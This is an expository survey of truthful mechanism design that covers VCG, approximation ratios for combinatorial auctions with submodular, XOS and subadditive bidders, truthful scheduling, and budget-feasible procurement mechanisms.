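VCG is hard to run because it requires so much information. With 30 items there are more than a billion bundles, and a bidder may value each one differently. A combinatorial auction, in which bidders have values for bundles, is therefore practical only if communication grows at most polynomially with the number of items m and the number of bidders. Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, notes that among the standard classes of valuations VCG meets this limit only for gross substitutes.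 With such valuations, a higher price for one item never makes a bidder drop another item whose price has not changed.

Using a good allocation instead of the best one, while still charging VCG payments, generally destroys truthfulness. For example, a greedy rule might hand out the items one by one, each to the bidder for whom it adds the most value. X goes to A, because 6 is more than 5. Y then adds 2 for either bidder, so the total is 8, and A's utility is 2 whoever gets Y. If A claims that X is worth only 4, X goes to B and Y goes to A, who pays 1 and has a utility of 4. The proof that VCG is truthful requires the exact maximum welfare, which the greedy rule doesn't find here.

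A maximal-in-range mechanism preserves the proof of truthfulness by fixing a short list of allocations in advance and always choosing the best one on the list. The simplest such mechanism sells everything to the bidder who values the whole bundle most. It achieves welfare of 8 in the example, where the optimum is 10, and at least 1/n of the optimum with n bidders.

A ratio below 1 in a combinatorial auction thus combines the welfare lost to limited communication with the welfare lost to requiring truthfulness. Separating the two requires comparing truthful mechanisms with algorithms that work under the same communication limit but for which reports are assumed to be truthful. Sometimes requiring truthfulness causes no further loss. For two bidders whose valuations are subadditive, meaning that two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values, no algorithm with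 polynomial communication guarantees a ratio above 1/2, and selling everything to the higher bidder is truthful and achieves 1/2.

### The best known ratios

Two narrower classes than subadditive valuations also matter. A valuation is submodular if an item adds less value the more the bidder already has. It is XOS if there are several lists of item values and each bundle is worth its highest total on any list. For example, a caterer may have several possible menus, with a value for every ingredient in each menu, and cook the one for which the delivered ingredients are worth the most. Every submodular valuation is XOS, and every XOS valuation is subadditive. All three classes exclude items that are worth more together than apart, such as a left and a right shoe.

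The table gives the best known ratios for many bidders and polynomial communication. Entries containing m are orders of magnitude with unspecified constants.

| Bidders' valuations | Algorithms that trust the reports | Deterministic truthful | Universally truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross substitutes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Submodular | 0.632 (limit 0.816) | √(log m / m) | 1/log log m |
| XOS | 0.632 (the best possible) | √(log m / m) | 1/log log m |
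| Subadditive | 0.5 (the best possible) | √(log m / m) | 1/(log log m)³ |

The figures for algorithms come from *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025). The last column also applies to the wider class of mechanisms that are truthful in expectation.

The ratio for submodular bidders has improved over two decades. According to *Breaking the Logarithmic Barrier for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Bidders* (Dobzinski, 2016), the first useful guarantee was of order 1/log² m, and later work raised it to 1/log m. Dobzinski's mechanism achieves 1/√(log m). Assadi and Singla reached 1/(log log m)³ in 2019, and *Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Subadditive Combinatorial Auctions* (Assadi, Kesselheim and Singla, 2020) raised this to 1/(log log m)². Rubinstein and Singla proved the current order of 1/log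 log m for all XOS bidders in *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (October 2026).

These orders are a poor guide to auctions of realistic size. If every hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were binary, then for a million items Dobzinski's ratio would be 0.22, the 2019 ratio 0.012 and the 2026 ratio 0.23. The 2019 mechanism would overtake Dobzinski's only when the number of items had more than about 187 million digits, while the 2026 mechanism would overtake it at about 65,000 items. The deterministic ratio for a million items would be 0.004, so randomised mechanisms would still have a large advantage at practical sizes.

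### Learning prices from other bidders

The randomised mechanisms in the last column set a price for each item. Bidders then come one at a time, and each buys the bundle they like best from the items left. This is truthful if no bidder can influence the prices they face. The difficulty is finding prices that lead to high welfare.

A price is good if the item sells about half the time. Suppose an item contributes w to the value of the best allocation and its price is p. If it sells, the seller receives p. If it does not, the bidder who should have had it could have bought it, so that bidder's utility includes at least w − p. Welfare is the sum of revenue and utilities, so on average the item contributes at least

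$$\tfrac12\,p + \tfrac12\,(w-p) = \tfrac12\,w .$$

Summing this over all items gives half of the optimum. The argument requires a way to divide a bundle's value among its items, which XOS valuations provide.

Assadi, Kesselheim and Singla search for the prices as follows.

1. Estimate the highest value that any bidder has for all the items together. Take as candidate prices half of this estimate, a quarter, an eighth and so on. For a million items, about 64 candidates are enough.
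2. Divide the bidders at random into seven groups.
3. Offer the first group each item at the middle one of its candidate prices. If the item sells, drop the lower half of its candidates, and otherwise drop the upper half.
4. Repeat this with the next five groups, which leaves one price per item, and offer the items to the last group at these prices.
5. Choose one of the seven rounds at random before starting. Only its sales are real.

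Each bidder takes part in one round and faces prices that depend only on earlier groups, so lying doesn't help. The mechanism loses welfare because six of the seven rounds are practice. For subadditive bidders it loses another factor of log log m, because the available proof that good prices exist is weaker for them.

Part of this loss comes from measuring the worst case over single profiles. If the bidders' valuations are independent draws from unknown distributions and the bidders arrive in a known order, Rubinstein and Singla find prices that secure nearly half of the expected optimum, using only about log log m past samples of each bidder's valuation. Half is the best possible guarantee in that setting, even with a single item and honest bidders. As in bilateral trade, taking the worst case over distributions instead of profiles turns a vanishing ratio into a constant.

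### How much of the gap is proved

The proved gaps between truthful mechanisms and algorithms that trust the reports are much smaller than the table of guarantees suggests.

*Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions* (Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2020) proved the first gap between what truthful mechanisms and non-truthful algorithms can guarantee with polynomial communication. For two XOS bidders, a non-truthful algorithm can guarantee 3/4 of the optimal welfare, but no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee more than 179/240, or about 0.746. The proof uses Dobzinski's theorem that, for two bidders, any such mechanism implies an equally good algorithm in which each bidder sends a single message without seeing the other's. The paper's new step was to show that no algorithm of this kind can achieve 3/4 with polynomial communication.

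*Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) found a wider gap for three bidders, each of whom either has subadditive values or wants one particular bundle. Algorithms that trust the bidders' reports can guarantee 1/2 of the optimal welfare in this setting, while deterministic truthful mechanisms can guarantee at most 0.366. Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang show that this gap cannot extend to large numbers of bidders, because with many bidders of both kinds even algorithms that trust the reports guarantee only 1/3.

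Nobody has proved a gap of this kind for submodular bidders, so a truthful mechanism with a constant ratio may exist. For two submodular bidders, Qiu gives one with a ratio of 0.618, the first above 1/2. It allocates some items at random. For the rest, both bidders report what each item would be worth to them, and the higher bidder may buy it at the lower bidder's value. The random allocation does well when the items partly substitute for each other, and the sale does well when the values are nearly additive.

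Much stronger limits apply if honesty must be the best choice in a stricter sense. When a mechanism exchanges several rounds of messages, researchers usually require honesty to be best only if the other bidders behave consistently with some valuation. Qiu requires it to be best even against behaviour that fits no valuation, such as that of a spiteful bidder B who plans to bid up bidder A's items only if A's first message is honest. Under this requirement, no deterministic mechanism with polynomial communication has a ratio above order (log m / m)^(1/7) for gross substitutes, although VCG achieves a ratio of 1 under the usual requirement. The two requirements coincide for a mechanism that collects complete reports all at once.

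The answer also depends on whether communication or computing time is limited. When computing time is limited, algorithms achieve a ratio of 0.632 for submodular bidders, while truthful mechanisms, even randomised ones, cannot do better than about 1/√m under a standard assumption of complexity theory. Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues explain that posted prices don't contradict this, because they require each bidder to find the best bundle at the given prices, which is itself too hard to compute for some submodular valuations. A limit on communication alone does not restrict bidders' computing time.

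### Truthful for every coin flip or only on average

For submodular bidders, nobody knows whether truthfulness in expectation allows a better ratio than universal truthfulness. *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski and Dughmi, 2009) proves that it does in a simpler setting, a restricted version of the auction of m identical items. With polynomial communication, universally truthful mechanisms cannot guarantee more than half of the optimum, while mechanisms that are truthful in expectation can guarantee a fraction as close to 1 as desired.

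Their mechanism extends the idea of a fixed list from allocations to lotteries. Each lottery on the list carries out one allocation with a probability between, say, 0.99 and 1, and otherwise sells nothing. Allocations in round lots, such as multiples of 512 items, have the highest probabilities. As a result, the best lottery gives each bidder one of a few easily found quantities, so the mechanism can find it exactly and quickly. With VCG payments, truthful bidding maximises each bidder's expected utility, and expected welfare is at least 99 per cent of the optimum.

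When a mechanism is truthful only in expectation, bidders who dislike risk might still lie to avoid a lottery that could cancel the sale. *An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (2010) therefore recommends such mechanisms only for bidders known to be risk-neutral. Universally truthful mechanisms don't have this restriction, and they too can be far more powerful than deterministic ones. *A Note on the Power of Truthful Approximation Mechanisms* (2009) describes an auction in which a universally truthful mechanism that picks a bidder at random guarantees 1/2, and the gap between it and deterministic truthful mechanisms that run in polynomial time is unbounded.

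That advantage depends on measuring average welfare. If a guarantee must hold for every outcome of the coin flips, universally truthful mechanisms are no better than deterministic ones, because each outcome comes from a deterministic truthful mechanism. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag, 2026) studies such a guarantee for dividing m indivisible goods between two agents without payments. Each agent's benchmark is the value the agent could secure by splitting the goods into two bundles and receiving the worse one. Deterministic and universally truthful mechanisms that allocate all the goods guarantee at most order 1/m of this benchmark, while a mechanism that is truthful in expectation guarantees 2/3 of it for every outcome of the coin flips.

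### When the goal is to finish early

VCG maximises a sum, so it does not guarantee an optimal outcome for other objectives. In Nisan and Ronen's scheduling problem, the goal is to minimise the time at which the last machine finishes. Suppose ten machines share ten tasks, and the first machine needs 59 minutes for each task while the others need 60. VCG gives every task to the first machine, which takes 590 minutes, while assigning one task to each machine would take 60. No truthful mechanism can always find the optimal schedule for this problem, even with unlimited computation and communication.

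Even so, VCG's ratio of n is the best of any deterministic truthful mechanism (lower is better here, because the ratio compares costs). *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best ratio for fractional mechanisms, which can split a task between machines, is exactly (n + 1)/2.

| Truthful mechanisms for n machines | Best known ratio | Proved limit |
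|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | n | n |
| Universally truthful | (n + 1)/2 plus order √(n log n) | (n + 1)/2 |
| Truthful in expectation | (n + 5)/2 | (n + 1)/2 |
| Fractional | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 |

The limit of (n + 1)/2 comes from a network of shared tasks. Suppose there are 11 machines and every task takes an hour. One machine has a task that only it can do, and it shares one task with each of the other ten. The best schedule gives the ten shared tasks to the other machines and finishes after one hour. Anastasiadis and colleagues embed this pattern in a much larger set of tasks and show that any truthful mechanism must then leave almost half of the shared tasks with some such machine, which needs about 1 + 5 = 6 hours.

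The limit also applies to mechanisms that are truthful in expectation. If such a mechanism gives a machine a task with probability 0.3, a fractional mechanism can give it 30 per cent of the task, and truthful reporting remains optimal. The highest average load on any machine is never more than the average finishing time, so the fractional mechanism does at least as well.

The guarantee for mechanisms that split tasks does not carry over to mechanisms that assign whole tasks at random. Suppose two machines share two one-hour tasks. Splitting both tasks equally takes one hour. Assigning each task by a separate coin flip also gives each machine an average load of one hour, but half the time both tasks land on the same machine, so the average time to finish both is 1.5 hours. For this reason, it is unknown whether any mechanism that is truthful in expectation attains a ratio of (n + 1)/2 for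 n machines. The best known one, from 2008, has a ratio within 2 of this. For 100 machines, (n + 1)/2 is 50.5, the best known ratio is 52.5 and the deterministic ratio is 100.

The ratio of a fractional mechanism depends on whether the benchmark schedule may also split tasks. With two machines and one task that takes either of them an hour, the best schedule takes an hour if the task must stay whole and half an hour if it can be split. Researchers normally compare fractional mechanisms with the best schedule that can split tasks. The limit of Anastasiadis and colleagues holds even against the best schedule that keeps tasks whole, so it also applies to randomised mechanisms.

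### Buying under a budget

Suppose a buyer with a fixed budget wants the most valuable set of items, and only the sellers know their own costs. VCG would find the best set but might pay more than the budget. Neogi, Pashkovich and Swamy (2025), in *Multidimensional Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design*, study sellers who own several items each. They first compare mechanisms with the fully informed optimum, the most valuable set whose total true cost fits within the budget.

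No useful guarantee is possible against this benchmark. Suppose a buyer has a budget of 100 dollars, and a single seller owns X, worth 1,000 to the buyer, and Y, worth 1.

1. If X costs the seller a billion dollars and Y costs 100, the buyer can afford only Y. Say the mechanism buys Y with probability q. It must pay at least 100 each time, or the seller would lose money.
2. If X costs 100 and Y costs nothing, the optimum is to buy both, for a value of 1,001. But the seller could report the costs from step 1 and earn at least 100q on average.
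3. Say the mechanism buys X with probability p if the seller reports the costs in step 2 honestly. It pays at most 100 on average, and the seller's average cost is 100p, so the seller's profit is at most 100 − 100p.
4. Truthfulness requires 100 − 100p to be at least 100q, so p + q is at most 1.

For a deterministic mechanism, p or q must be 0, so it gets nothing in the first case or at most 1 out of 1,001 in the second. Raising the value of X brings the ratio arbitrarily close to 0. A randomised mechanism can set both probabilities to 1/2, so its ratio is at most about 1/2. Neogi and colleagues prove that with n items, no randomised mechanism has a ratio above 1/n.

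The best result that any truthful mechanism could achieve on a given input is the same as the optimum, because for every input some truthful mechanism happens to offer each seller in the best set exactly the right price. A benchmark that allows a good ratio must therefore be well below the optimum on some inputs.

Neogi and colleagues blame the bad ratio on sellers who supply most of the value, and they remove one seller's contribution from the benchmark:

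$$\max_{S \text{ affordable}}\;\min_i\; v(S \text{ without seller } i\text{'s items}).$$

If ten sellers each contribute 10 to the best set, the benchmark is at least 90 out of 100. With only one seller, as in the example, the benchmark is 0 and any mechanism meets it. Randomised truthful mechanisms achieve a constant ratio against this benchmark when the buyer's valuation is XOS. They use a random half of the sellers only to estimate how much value the budget can buy. From the other half, they choose the set that maximises value minus a multiple of cost, with a cap on the value, and VCG payments stay within the budget. A dominant seller would make the estimate unreliable, because the sample would either contain that seller or miss most of the value.

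A mechanism can therefore have a constant ratio and still buy almost nothing from a market with a dominant seller. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a meaningful comparison in other markets, but a buyer who faces such a seller learns little from the ratio.

### Welfare, profit and two more benchmarks

When each seller has one item, a constant ratio is possible even against a fully informed benchmark. *From Welfare to Utility* (Eden, Goldner and colleagues, 2026) defines its benchmark as the best outcome for a buyer who knows every cost, pays each seller exactly that cost and stays within the budget. The paper applies this benchmark to both welfare (the buyer's value minus the sellers' costs) and the buyer's utility (value minus payments).

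For welfare, their deterministic mechanism has a ratio of 1/(2 + √2), or about 0.293, and no deterministic mechanism can exceed 0.414. If one seller offers more than about 41 per cent of the best welfare available from all the others, their mechanism buys from that seller alone. Otherwise, it ranks the sellers by value per dollar of cost and adds them in that order as long as each one's cost is no more than a share of the budget proportional to its value.

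For the buyer's utility, no truthful mechanism guarantees any positive share, even with one seller. Suppose the service is worth 1 and the budget is 1. Let x(c) be the probability that the mechanism buys at a cost of c, and let A(c) be the average of x over all costs between c and 1. A seller with cost c could claim any higher cost, and to prevent this the mechanism must leave the seller a profit of (1 − c)A(c). The buyer's utility is at most

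$$(1-c)\,\big(x(c) - A(c)\big),$$

compared with a benchmark of 1 − c. To guarantee 10 per cent, x(c) must exceed A(c) by at least 0.1 at every cost. But then A falls by at least 0.1 whenever 1 − c shrinks by a factor of e. It starts at no more than 1, so after more than ten such steps it would be negative.

Eden and colleagues therefore assume that the buyer knows the distribution of each seller's cost. They also change the benchmark from a buyer who knows the costs to the best truthful mechanism that respects the budget, and a simple posted-price mechanism achieves 1/5 of the new benchmark. The difference between the benchmarks can be large. If the only seller's cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a buyer who knows the cost has an average utility of 1/2. The best truthful mechanism offers a price of 1/2, which the seller accepts half the time, for an average utility of 1/4. That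 offer has a ratio of 1 against the new benchmark and 1/2 against the old one.

*Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Submodular Welfare Maximization in Procurement Auctions* (2026) uses another benchmark. Its mechanism's welfare is at least 3.28 per cent of the best set's value, minus that set's full cost and a small error. If the best set is worth 100 and costs 1, the guarantee is about 2.3 out of a possible 99. If it costs 4, the guarantee is negative, although the best welfare is still 96.
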